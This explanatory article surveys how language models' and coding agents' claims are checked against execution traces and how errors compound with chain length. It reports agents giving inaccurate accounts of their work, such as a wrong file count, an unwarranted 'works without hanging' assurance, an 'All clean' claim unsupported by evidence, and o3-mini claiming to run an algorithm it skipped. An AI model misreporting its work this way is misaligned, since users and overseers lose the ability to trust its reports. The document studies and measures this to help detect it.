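# Checking language models' claims against execution traces, and how error grows with chain length

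## What counts as a claim, a trace and a hallucination

Checking a language model's claims against an execution trace means comparing what the model states about a computation, or about work it has done, with a machine-made record of what actually ran. This check is needed because one task can produce many statements about values, files and tests, and whoever receives the result seldom watches the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent's own account becomes the main record of a job, both for the developer and for the next agent that takes over. A false line in that account can then mislead everyone who relies on it. Two further questions are whether errors accumulate as the chain of steps gets longer and whether running real code limits them.

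### Models, tools and traces

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce text. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, based on its context, which is all the text it has available at that moment. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such models "reasoning systems"; they are also known as "thinking models".

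A chain of thought is only text, so a model can write that a loop ran nine times without running any loop. To run code, it needs a tool call. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model writes a structured request that names a tool and gives the arguments. Other software carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another request. Execution grounding means getting a result from code that ran instead of from the model's prose.

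An agent is a model inside such a loop, together with the software (the scaffolding) that gives it tools and memory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight.

An execution trace is an ordered record of what happened during a run, including commands, outputs, exit codes (the number a program returns when it finishes, zero by convention for success) and variable values. Traces vary in detail. A debugger can log every variable after every line, while an agent's log often holds only the commands and their output. The model may also have seen less than the trace contains. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a set of test environments for false claims, separates what the model sees from the reference in its terminal tasks. The reference consists of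 the true state of the files and processes and the command history. The model gets up to 60,000 characters of terminal output, with the middle cut out of longer logs. A model can therefore be wrong about a file because it never received the relevant line, but its claim is still wrong.

A claim is one checkable statement about a value, an action or a result. An agent's closing message usually contains several claims, so the share of messages with an error is usually higher than the share of claims that are wrong. Yang and colleagues scored 2,356 claims from 409 closing messages, an average of nearly six per message.

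### A five-line program

Suppose someone asks a model to work out, by reading alone, what this program does. The third column comes from a real run.

| Line | Code | Trace | Model's stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a = 4` | a = 4 | a = 4 |
| 2 | `b = a + 3` | b = 7 | b = 7 |
| 3 | `c = a * b` | c = 28 | c = 24 |
| 4 | `d = c - 10` | d = 18 | d = 14 |
| 5 | `print(d + b)` | prints 25 | prints 21 |

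Three of the five stated values are false, but the model made only one mistake, at line 3. Given its value of 24 for c, the subtraction at line 4 and the addition at line 5 are correct. The step error rate is the probability that a step is wrong given that the steps before it were right, so it includes line 3 and excludes lines 4 and 5. Studies of simulated execution often look for the first line where the stated values differ from the trace. If the model had also made a mistake at line 4 and happened to get 18, its final answer would have been right, and checking only that answer would have missed both mistakes.

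The pattern is common in real outputs. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) compared four reasoning models' predictions of the results of 427 programs with real runs. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash evaluated 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 instead of 8 and carried the 9 into later terms. *The Path Not Taken* (2026) describes a largely correct simulation that failed because the model miscounted characters, and another in which the model misunderstood Python's `splitlines()` function and based its answer on that misunderstanding.

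### Four faults

A wrongly simulated value, like the 24 above, arises when the model does the computing itself. The trace comes from somebody else's run.

An agent that does run the program can still misreport its real output, for example by telling its user 52 when the tool returned 25. Yang and colleagues found a coding agent that had created four new to-do files beside six old ones and reported the count as going from 6 to 14. The work was real, but the directory listing held ten files. Abdollahi and colleagues have a category with a confusingly similar name, "misreporting final output", for cases such as a model that correctly worked out the string "aaayyyaba" but answered "aaayyyaab". That model had no program output to report and had miscopied the result of its own simulation.

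Reading a value and simulating one seem to be quite different abilities. In HalluWorld's gridworlds (small simulated rooms with doors and objects), GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 0.4% of questions about what was in view and 25.3% of questions about cause and effect, such as what an action would do.

Fabricated execution is a claim to have run something that never ran. Suppose the model simulates all five lines correctly and writes, "I ran the program and it printed 25." The value is right, but the model never ran the program. A checker that compares only values will pass this claim. Catching it requires searching the trace for the call, and the trace must be complete enough that a missing call is evidence that the program didn't run.

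Overstated success is harder to identify, because no single value in the trace contradicts it. The agent runs the program once, gets exit code zero, and announces that the program works for any starting number. In one session examined by Yang and colleagues, a rebuilt plugin passed a startup test in 19 milliseconds against a mock client, a stand-in for the real service, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. The user tried it at once and it hung. Claims of this kind were the largest group in their taxonomy of agents' false reports.

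### Contradicted, unsupported, dishonest

The plugin case shows why "false" is too coarse a word. When the agent wrote its assurance, the trace neither contradicted nor established it. Yang and colleagues mark both contradicted and unsupported claims as unfaithful but distinguish between them, noting that a gap in support "does not by itself establish factual falsity".

A claim can move from the weaker category to the stronger. An agent ran the code checker Biome through a filter that kept only a summary line with the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none). The agent reported "All clean", but the summary showed only that a check had run. A later validation found a formatting error.

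How much evidence a claim needs is partly a matter of convention. Under Yang and colleagues' annotation rules, a claim isn't unfaithful just because it wasn't tested, and they left a claim unresolved when the records didn't show the state of the work (56 of the 395 in their collection of admitted errors). Their automatic detector was sometimes stricter than the annotators. In one case, an agent claimed that the command `npm install` had generated a certain file. The file had been absent before, the installation succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. The annotators accepted the inference, but the detector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. Evidence must also concern the right object. Another agent called its fix "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of an older version.

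Checking a claim against a trace doesn't settle whether the model lied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information presented as factual, with no mention of intent, and deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal. A trace records commands and outputs but not goals, so the same trace could fit either a mistake or a lie.

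Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, a short factoring program and the number 6,340,427. They told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written and to state at the end whether it had skipped anything. The number is 1,861 × 3,407, so a faithful run tries every divisor from 2 to 1,861. In its reasoning, the model instead reached an answer by heuristic checks. Halstead and Westover think that when a model falsely claims to have done such a task, it can be unclear whether the cause is hallucination, a wish to please the user, or deliberate deception.

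For checking against a trace, the workable definition of a hallucination is a claim that the trace contradicts or doesn't support, whatever its cause. Some authors call this "confabulation".

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar but more formal definition. It starts from a reference world model $W = (S, H, R)$, where $S$ contains the possible states, $H$ the possible histories, and $R$ the rules for which combinations can occur. It adds a view, the part of the world the language model can see, and a policy $P$ for settling conflicts between sources. A truth function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ then labels each claim $c$ that the model makes in response to input $x$ as true, false or unknown. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is labelled false.

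An executable program can serve as the reference world. For the five lines above, the states are the variable values, the history is the list of commands, the rules are Python's, and the policy is to trust recorded output over the model's arithmetic. The claim "c is 24" is then false. The claim "The program works for any starting number" is unknown if the trace holds a single run, so Liu and colleagues wouldn't count it as a hallucination, but the trace-based definition does. Liu and colleagues also mean to exclude errors of incentive, in which a model may detect its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. Their formal test can't exclude these errors because it checks only whether a claim is false. Their advice that a checker should treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims applies under either definition.

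### How long is a chain?

Chain length is the number of dependent steps in a task. The five-line program has a chain length of five, because each line after the first uses the result of the line before it. Five unrelated assignments would be five separate chains, each of length one.

An agent's steps are harder to count, so studies use turns (messages from the user), tool calls, tokens or minutes instead, and these units are not interchangeable. Yang and colleagues measured the work that followed when a user challenged a false claim. The median case took 3 user turns, 19 tool calls, about 5,300 output tokens (for the cases with usable token records) and 5.6 minutes. A finding that errors rise "after 20 steps" is therefore unclear unless the study specifies which unit it counted as a step.

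The same goes for horizon length, the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls to a set level, usually 50%. A related measure replaces steps with human working time and error-free runs with task success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence up to December 2025, put the best systems at 50% success on software tasks that take people just over two hours, but at 80% only on tasks that take 25 minutes. Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% therefore cut the horizon to about a fifth.

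### What it means for a model to catch its own error

The phrase covers four arrangements. In the simplest, the model checks itself in the same context. The user asks whether the values are right while the faulty "c = 24" is still in the text. Halstead and Westover's closing question to o3-mini was of this kind. One worry here is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to err more often when its context contains its own earlier errors.

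Alternatively, a new copy of the model gets the program and the stated values without the earlier reasoning. That reasoning can't influence it, but it still has to simulate line 3 and may well make an error there too.

When the model has the trace, it only has to compare the claim, c = 24, with the recorded value, c = 28.

Finally, the checker can be something else. A short script can check a column of numbers, but checking a claim like "All clean" requires a reader of prose, usually another model. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built with GPT-6 Astra, is a checker of this kind. It receives the agent's whole message and the log up to that point, but nothing the user wrote afterwards.

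Real conversations mix these. The agent that miscounted the to-do files corrected itself only after the user asked how 6 had become 14 and it had listed the directory again. Since the user raised the doubt and a tool call supplied the information, the episode is poor evidence that the model would have noticed the error on its own.

### Scoring a detector

Take 100 claims, 20 of them faulty, and a detector that raises 16 alarms.

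| | Faulty claims | Sound claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| No alarm | 8 | 76 | 84 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, 12/16 or 75%. Recall is the share of faulty claims that the detector catches, 12/20 or 60%. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, here 67%, and drops sharply if either is low. For example, a detector that flags all 100 claims has perfect recall but 20% precision, so its F1 is 33%. Accuracy is misleading because a detector that never raises an alarm is correct on 80 of the 100 claims.

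Some papers give macro-F1, which averages the F1 for faulty claims with the F1 for sound ones. In the table, those scores are 67% and 93%, so macro-F1 is 80%. The table's counts are invented, but Yang and colleagues got a similar macro-F1, 80.42%, when they simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims. Its recall on those claims was only 59.71%, so it missed about two in five.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. If the same detector from the table, with 60% recall and alarms on 5% of sound claims, checks 1,000 claims of which 20 are faulty, it catches 12 of the faulty claims but also raises 49 false alarms. Its precision falls from 75% to 20%. A detector that does well on a test set with many planted errors can therefore be close to useless on logs where errors are rare.

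## Comparing a model's stated values with a real program run

Stated values are the easiest claims to check because a short script can compare them with the values from a real run. The hard part is extracting clean values from the model's prose and matching each one to the right point in the run.

### The procedure

1. Run the program on the same input with logging switched on. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes doing this with Snoop, a Python debugging tool that records each executed line, each call and return, and each changed variable.
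2. Parse the model's text into entries that give a step, a variable and a value.
3. Match each entry to a moment in the log. Inside a loop the same line runs many times, so the line number has to come with an iteration number.
4. Read forward to the first entry that differs from the log. This is the first divergence.
5. For every later entry, redo that single step from the values the model had stated just before it.

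The last step separates new errors from inherited ones. In the five-line program, the wrong values at lines 4 and 5 were inherited from line 3. If the model had happened to give the correct value of 18 at line 4, that would have been a new error, because 18 doesn't follow from its wrong value at line 3.

| | Follows from the model's own earlier values | Doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the log | Correct step | New error that lands on the right value |
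| Differs from the log | Inherited error | New error |

Redoing a step requires a complete starting state. This is easy to get for simple arithmetic, but a model simulating a larger program often states only some of the variables, which may not be enough to compute the correct next values.

### Where parsing and alignment fail

Models don't reliably write values where a parser expects them. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) presents a benchmark in which models predict, without tools, what 371 Python and C++ programs will print and what their variables will hold partway through. Of 11,151 responses, 1,231 broke the required answer format, and 276 of those still contained the right answer. A strict parser would have rejected about 6% of all correct predictions. A comparison that ignored only the whitespace around an answer would also have rejected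 twelve answers that the benchmark accepted as equivalent data.

A comparison can also fail because the model's values and the reference values come from different points in the run. One program in the benchmark loops over 1,002 characters, and the question asks for three variables just before iteration 502, when 501 iterations have finished. A model that reports the values one iteration later may have simulated everything correctly and still be marked wrong. The reference values can also be unreliable. The benchmark's builders dropped two programs whose output varied between runs, and a later audit found misidentified checkpoints in seven cases.

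A model may also skip steps, or find a formula that gives the result without a loop. A missing value isn't a false claim, but the first divergence can occur among the missing values and go undetected. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) avoids much of this by fixing the format in advance. It prompts the model to predict the output of every print statement in execution order, so the tenth prediction corresponds to the tenth printed item. But if the model omits a prediction, every later one is misaligned.

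### Step-to-first-error and State-Space Jaccard

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, scored this comparison in two ways. They gave twelve models, from Llama-3.1-8B to o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, a list of 8, 12 or 16 numbers to rearrange into a target order by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and depths ranged from 1 to 60. They prompted the models to write each swap followed by the resulting list, which makes the claimed states easy to extract. Each model got 5,000 puzzles per condition, and some conditions included hints or a solver. They also tested seven other task families for comparison, including short Python programs without loops. The "deterministic horizon" is the depth at which a model's unaided accuracy drops below 50%, which was between 19 and 31 for these models.

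Step-to-first-error is the number of the first step whose claimed state is wrong. If $\sigma_0$ is the starting list, $o_i$ the $i$-th swap and $s_i$ the list the model states after it, then

$$\mathrm{SFE} = \min\{\, i : s_i \neq o_i \circ \cdots \circ o_1(\sigma_0) \,\}.$$

The formula printed in the paper is off by one. It stops at $o_{i-1}$, which would pair each stated list with the point in the run just before its swap, but the prompt and the scoring algorithm both use the point just after.

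State-Space Jaccard measures how much the claimed states overlap with the real ones. Let $T$ be the set of lists that the model's swaps really produce, and $M$ the set of lists it claims, both including the start:

$$\mathrm{SSJ} = \frac{|T \cap M|}{|T \cup M|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|T \cap M|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|T \cap M|}{|T|}.$$

Guo and colleagues print a short failed run that works well as a toy case. Positions count from zero.

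| Step | Swap | Real list | Claimed list | SSJ so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 3 1 4 2 5 | 3 1 4 2 5 | 1 |
| 1 | positions 0 and 1 | 1 3 4 2 5 | 1 3 4 2 5 | 1 |
| 2 | positions 1 and 2 | 1 4 3 2 5 | 1 4 2 3 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | positions 2 and 3 | 1 4 2 3 5 | 1 4 3 2 5 | 1 |

Step-to-first-error is 2. After that step, the two sets share two of four distinct lists, so the State-Space Jaccard score is 2/4, and precision and recall are both 2/3. Step 3 is an inherited error, since the model correctly swapped positions 2 and 3 of its claimed list to get 1 4 3 2 5, but that list was already wrong. The score then returns to 1 even though two of the three claimed lists are wrong, because the sets ignore order and the model happened to visit the right lists in the wrong order. State-Space Jaccard therefore measures drift and can't replace a step-by-step comparison.

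The average score over many runs fell steadily, from 0.83 at depth 5 to 0.45 at depth 20, 0.23 at depth 30 and 0.04 at depth 50. Precision dropped from 0.93 at depth 5 to 0.41 at depth 30. Recall dropped from 0.89 to 0.35 over the same range, and to 0.07 at depth 50. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, the precision and recall curves can't show whether models leave out true states or invent false ones, because the model's set of states and the program's both grow by about one list per step. Precision exceeds recall only when the model repeats a list or writes a step that the parser can't read.

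The distinction between new and inherited errors also matters for the per-step error rates, which were 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. The 8.9% rate makes sense only if it counts just new errors, since a wrong list normally stays wrong. The 3.1% rate is hard to reconcile with the overlap scores. At that rate, a run of 50 steps should contain about 25 correct lists on average before its first error, which puts recall near 0.5, not 0.07. Deep puzzles use longer lists and probably have a higher error rate, and the overlap score counts unreadable steps as errors, but the gap is large. The decline is therefore more credible than its exact steepness.

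The study graded final answers by applying the model's swaps to the starting list, without checking the claimed lists. A model could therefore pass by choosing every swap correctly, even if it misstated the list along the way.

### Nine ways to go wrong

Regular expressions work for lists of numbers in brackets, but Abdollahi and colleagues relied on people to check free-form reasoning about ordinary code. They had four reasoning models from 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet) predict the result of each of the 427 programs on twelve inputs: five ordinary, five at the edge of what the program allows, and two invalid. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the source of the programs and the type of input. For each failed run, three authors independently marked where the model's reasoning first diverged from the real execution and why, and three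 others reviewed the labels.

On valid inputs, more than half of the first divergences occurred at basic statements such as assignments and arithmetic, and another 143 occurred at print statements. Complicated control flow wasn't the main cause, and the programs that models failed on had fewer branches on average than those they got right. The later checkpoint benchmark also showed no consistent link between branching and error.

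The nine categories below cover 1,400 failures on valid inputs, added up from the study's counts.

| Error type | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | Gemini counted 96 elements in a list of 100 |
| Indexing | 127 | Claude read `range(-11, 0, -1)` as eleven values, but it is empty |
| Misreporting the final output | 116 | Gemini worked out a string correctly, then swapped its last two letters |
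| Skipping statements | 113 | Gemini left out updates inside a loop |
| Lack of verification | 99 | Claude accepted 2639 as prime, though it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
| Misreading the input | 97 | A model mistakes the length of a string |
| Control flow | 89 | Gemini judged two different characters equal in an `if` condition |
| Misjudging a built-in function | 55 | Claude gave a wrong MD5 hash |
| Hallucination | 34 | Claude computed part of a list, then made up the large numbers |

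"Hallucination" is much narrower here than in the trace-based definition, under which all 1,400 failures would count. The category's share is small because annotators rarely saw a model abandon the computation and invent a result. Most false values came from computations the model attempted but got wrong.

Computation errors made up nearly half the total, so Abdollahi and colleagues tried to repair a sample of 439. They located each mistake by hand, wrote and ran a short Python expression for the calculation, and had the model continue from the correct part of its reasoning and the true value. Errors fell to 181, a repair rate of just over 58%. This is encouraging, but people did the hardest part, finding the errors. There was also no comparison group in which the model simply tried again, so some of the gain may come from a second attempt. The remaining failures are perhaps more informative,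 because models sometimes failed to use the correct value even when given it, or made a new mistake later.

### Right answers on wrong values

Abdollahi and colleagues annotated only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so their counts leave out runs that reached the right answer because the errors cancelled out or didn't matter. They do document 116 misreporting cases, in which the model reasoned correctly but gave a wrong answer.

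Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CoRE*, looked for cases where models predict a program's output correctly but get its intermediate values wrong, which they call "superficial execution". They logged runs of Python solutions to 60 problems and used the logs to write 243 questions, such as what a variable holds just after a loop breaks. When GPT-5 answered directly, it scored 84.62 on outputs, under a strict measure that requires correct answers for every version of a problem and every test. It correctly answered only 18.96% of the questions about intermediate values. When asked to reason step by step, it correctly answered 64.93% of them.

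I would not put much weight on the exact size of that gap. Each question was a separate task, so a wrong reply doesn't prove that GPT-5 relied on a wrong value when it predicted the output. Also, with step-by-step reasoning, seven of the eight models scored between 63% and 68% on the intermediate questions, while their output scores ranged from 34% to 88%. Such a narrow band is odd, and could mean that a fixed share of the questions is ambiguous or has a faulty answer key.

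The checkpoint benchmark covers newer models and allows a cleaner comparison. With high reasoning effort, gpt-5.6-sol correctly predicted 77.0% of final outputs on the longer inputs. On the same inputs, it gave the correct variable values inside the loop in 65.5% of cases and just after the loop in 63.5%, so in at least 46 of the 400 cases it got the output right and the mid-loop values wrong. The model again answered the output and variable questions in separate sessions, and the variable questions were harder to begin with because they usually required several values at once.

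*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) provides the best evidence that a response can combine a wrong trace with a right answer. It uses iGSM, a set of synthetic school maths problems that specify exactly which quantities a solution needs and how they depend on each other, so a program can check each written step. Models trained on examples with scrambled words in 10% of the reasoning sentences answered almost as accurately as models trained on clean examples, even though none of their reasoning traces passed the check. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the steps before it are valid, though most of the stated values may still have been true, because a single garbled sentence can make a whole trace fail.

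### Writing code to check the steps

These checks require a program to run. Most reasoning has none, so some work from 2026 has a model turn each step into code. *Code Consistency Preference Optimization Verification for Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an algorithm, for use during training, that translates a step into code, runs the code several times, and scores the step by the share of runs whose result matches the step's claim. It keeps only steps that score above a threshold. Repeated runs help if the code or its environment behaves unpredictably, but for ordinary arithmetic they return the same number every time.

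*VeryTrace* (2026) uses a more structured intermediate form. Its prompt sorts steps into assumptions, deductions, computations and conclusions. Every computation needs an expression and a list of the variables it updates, and every step must list the earlier facts or steps it depends on. These links help with inherited errors. A step that subtracts 10 from an incorrect 24 is locally valid, so a checker with no record of where the 24 came from would approve it.

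Checking a model's answer by running code it wrote is weakest where the model translates the problem into code. If the model misreads the problem and writes code from the same misreading, the code will reproduce the error instead of exposing it. A logged run of an existing program doesn't have this weakness, because the program predates the model's claims.

### Training on execution traces

Execution logs can also supply training material, on the theory that a model shown many correct runs will simulate code better. *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the logs to filter explanations written by a large model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct. The model explains step by step what a piece of code does and lists the program's states in a machine-readable format. A script compares these states with those in the log and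 discards explanations that don't match. The researchers sampled each explanation five times to get usable ones for harder problems, and dropped any over 8,000 tokens. The resulting dataset, TracePile, contains 2.6 million explanations.

The filter checks intermediate states for the algorithmic problems, but only the final result for the mathematical ones, which make up 45% of the collection. Some of the mathematical explanations may well reach the right answer through wrong steps. The length limit also removes the long runs in which models most need practice.

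Further training on TracePile raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on nine maths tests from 57.4% to 64.8%, but Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 50.9% to 44.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Chen and colleagues also compared training sets on one model, Qwen-2.5-Coder, following each with the same general training. With TracePile, the model scored 35.5% on predicting program outputs, compared with 29.8% with no extra set and 17.6% with a set that supervised only inputs and outputs. On school maths, ordinary worked solutions did slightly better than TracePile. TracePile seems to help with tasks that involve following a process. But all these tests score final answers, so they don't show whether the trained models' stated intermediate values became more accurate.

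Other projects start from the log and have a model write the explanation afterwards. *The Imitation Game* (2026) gives a model the solution code and its logged output, with instructions to write an explanation only if the program's answer matches the known one. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) omits the explanation and pairs code directly with logs. A model inserts 15 to 25 logging points into each file, and the files then run in isolated environments. Empty or inconsistent traces ruled out about 75% of the files, leaving 1.3 million pairs in 14 languages. This method favours code that runs easily on its own.

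A model can also learn to produce the log itself. *Debugging code world models* (2026) describes models that predict, line by line, the next statement to execute and the variable values after it. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) extends the idea to debugger commands such as stepping into a function. Training on execution traces can greatly improve simulation. For an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model, *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites a rise from 44.6% to 73.9% on CRUXEval, an older test with 800 short functions, after Python traces were added to the training data. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. The log such a model writes is still a prediction, and checking it requires a real run.

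## Mathematical models of how error grows with chain length

How far a language model gets before its first mistake depends on its error rate per step and on whether that rate changes along the chain. In the simplest formula, the rate is constant.

### A constant error rate

Let $p$ be the probability that a step is right, given that all earlier steps were right. The chance of getting two steps right is $p \times p$, and the chance of getting $t$ steps right is $p^t$. Setting this equal to a chosen success level $s$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon length $H$:

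$$p^{H} = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Step accuracy $p$ | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.98 | 34 steps | 11 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 223 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that the length of task a model can finish may keep growing while its scores on short tasks level off. For a small error rate $e = 1 - p$, the 50% horizon is about $0.69/e$, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising step accuracy from 90% to 91% adds less than one step to the horizon, but raising it from 98% to 99% adds about 35. The paper applies this to a finding by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, that the 50% horizon on software tasks doubled every seven months. Under the formula, each doubling requires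 only that the error rate halve.

The derivation assumes that step accuracy is constant and independent of earlier steps, and that the model never corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration. In their running-sum experiments, accuracy fell as the task went on.

In *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) write the chance of a fully correct chain as $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_t$, where $p_k$ is the chance that step $k$ is right given that all earlier steps were. This product is valid whether or not errors are independent. Errors can cluster after the first mistake without affecting it, because the chain is already incorrect by then. To get $p^t$, all the $p_k$ must equal $p$.

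They can differ even if the model is equally reliable throughout every run. Suppose half of all tasks have a step error rate of 0.1% and the other half 1.9%. The average is 1%, but the 50% horizon is about 115 steps, compared with 69 under a uniform rate of 1%. After 500 steps, 30% of runs are still error-free, compared with 0.7% under the uniform rate. The hard tasks fail early, so the surviving runs are mostly on easy tasks. The 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon in this invented mixture, and about a third under a constant rate. The software time horizons in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also differed by a factor of about five. A spread of task difficulty may be part of the reason, though those horizons are measured in minutes of human work rather than steps.

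### LeCun's argument against autoregressive models

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula to argue that autoregressive language models, which write each token from the ones before it, are "doomed". In his posts, which the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, $e$ is the probability that a token leaves the tree of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. He argued that training can reduce $e$ but can't eliminate the problem, and that solving it would require models that aren't autoregressive. He was still calling these models doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

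With a 1% error rate per token, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is almost never correct. Models write coherent texts much longer than that, which is consistent with the formula if $e$ is very small. With an error rate of 0.007% per token, a 10,000-token answer is correct about half the time.

The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that an answer can never return to the tree. In a 2024 interview recounted in Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun himself called independence between token errors a strong assumption, and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether the process might correct itself. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but treats it as an empirical question whether errors in trained systems with a verifier are independent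 and unrecoverable.

A small extension shows how much depends on recovery. Let a correct run go wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and let a wrong run return to the correct state with probability $r$. The chance of being right at step $t$ is then

$$\frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^t .$$

With $e$ at 1% and $r$ at 5%, this levels off at 83% instead of falling to zero. At step 69, only half the runs have been error-free, but 84% are in the correct state. Recovery is harder in a chain of program values than in ordinary prose, because a model that has written "c = 24" instead of 28 usually has to go back and recompute c.

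### An error rate that rises along the chain

Guo and colleagues let the step error rate increase with the step's position $d$:

$$e(d) = e_0 + g\,d .$$

The chance that all of the first $m$ steps are right is the product of the terms $1 - e(i)$. Since $1-x$ is never more than $\exp(-x)$, and $1 + 2 + \cdots + m = m(m+1)/2$,

$$\prod_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(1-e(i)\bigr) \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-e_0 m - g\,\frac{m(m+1)}{2}\right).$$

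The first term in the exponent gives the same decay as a constant error rate. The second term grows with the square of the chain length, so accuracy falls faster in long chains.

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, Guo and colleagues estimated $e_0 = 0.02$ and $g = 0.001$ from their number-rearranging puzzles. These values give an error rate of 2.1% at step 1 and 5% at step 30. The table compares the exact product with the reported accuracies and with the accuracies predicted by a constant error rate, chosen to match the accuracy at depth 10.

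| Puzzle depth | Reported accuracy | Rising rate | Constant rate of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| 22 | about 50% | 49% | 58% |
| 30 | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| 50 | below 10% beyond this depth | 10% | 29% |

The constant-rate curve is clearly too flat. Guo and colleagues' statistical comparison also favours the rising rate, which has an AIC of 892 against 1,247 for a constant rate (AIC penalises extra parameters, and lower is better). Adding a squared term to the error rate lowers the AIC further, to 861, but they keep the straight line because it is easier to interpret. The data therefore support some upward bend but don't settle its exact form.

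If the rate rises during a run, the doubling rule no longer holds. Halving $e_0$ extends GPT-4o's horizon from 22 steps to only 29, and eliminating $e_0$ extends it to 37. Extending the horizon further would require reducing $g$.

But the curve doesn't show that the error rate rises during a run. Guo and colleagues fitted $e_0$ and $g$ to overall accuracy at each puzzle depth, not to error rates measured at each step. They say the two match only under an error model they haven't verified. Their grading also ignores the stated lists.

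Deeper puzzles are also larger, which could explain the falling accuracy without any rise in the error rate during a run. A list of 8 numbers never needs more than 28 swaps, so deeper puzzles require lists of 12 or 16 numbers. Suppose the error rate is constant within every run but higher for harder puzzles, say about 2.5% at depth 10, 3.5% at depth 30 and 4.5% at depth 50. Accuracy would then be roughly 78%, 34% and 10%. Guo and colleagues point out that two other task families vary the length at fixed sizes and give GPT-4o similar horizons, 21 and 23. But a constant error rate of 3.1%, which is what they measured after a correct step, would also give a horizon of 22. Telling the explanations apart requires measuring the error rate at each position on tasks of one size, counting only runs that have been correct so far. The limit of 8,192 visible output tokens may also have cut off some of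 the longest answers.

Other formulas bend for different reasons. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes small errors that build up inside the network and change the output only after crossing a threshold. It has two parameters, a noise rate per token and a number of possible "error directions". In *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026), each step multiplies the existing deviation from the ideal path by roughly a factor $\rho$ and adds new noise with variance $\sigma^2$. After $N$ steps, starting from no deviation, the total variance is

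$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \rho^2 + \rho^4 + \cdots + \rho^{2(N-1)}\right).$$

With $\rho = 1$, fifty steps accumulate 50 units of noise. With $\rho = 1.05$ they accumulate about 1,270, and with $\rho = 0.95$ the total never exceeds about 10. A chain's stability therefore depends on small differences in $\rho$ around 1, and researchers would have to measure $\rho$ for each task. The formula also suits gradual drift better than program values, because a program value that is slightly off is as wrong as one that is far off.

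### When only a few tokens matter

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to treating all tokens alike. Key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, depend on distant context or general knowledge, while nearby words largely determine the rest. If $k$ of $n$ tokens are key,

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

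How $k$ grows with $n$ matters most. The table below illustrates this, starting with 90 key tokens in a text of 1,000, with $e_{\text{key}}$ set to 1% and the other tokens assumed never to be wrong.

| Growth of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 40% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| With the square root of length | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
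| With the logarithm of length | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| None after the first 90 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

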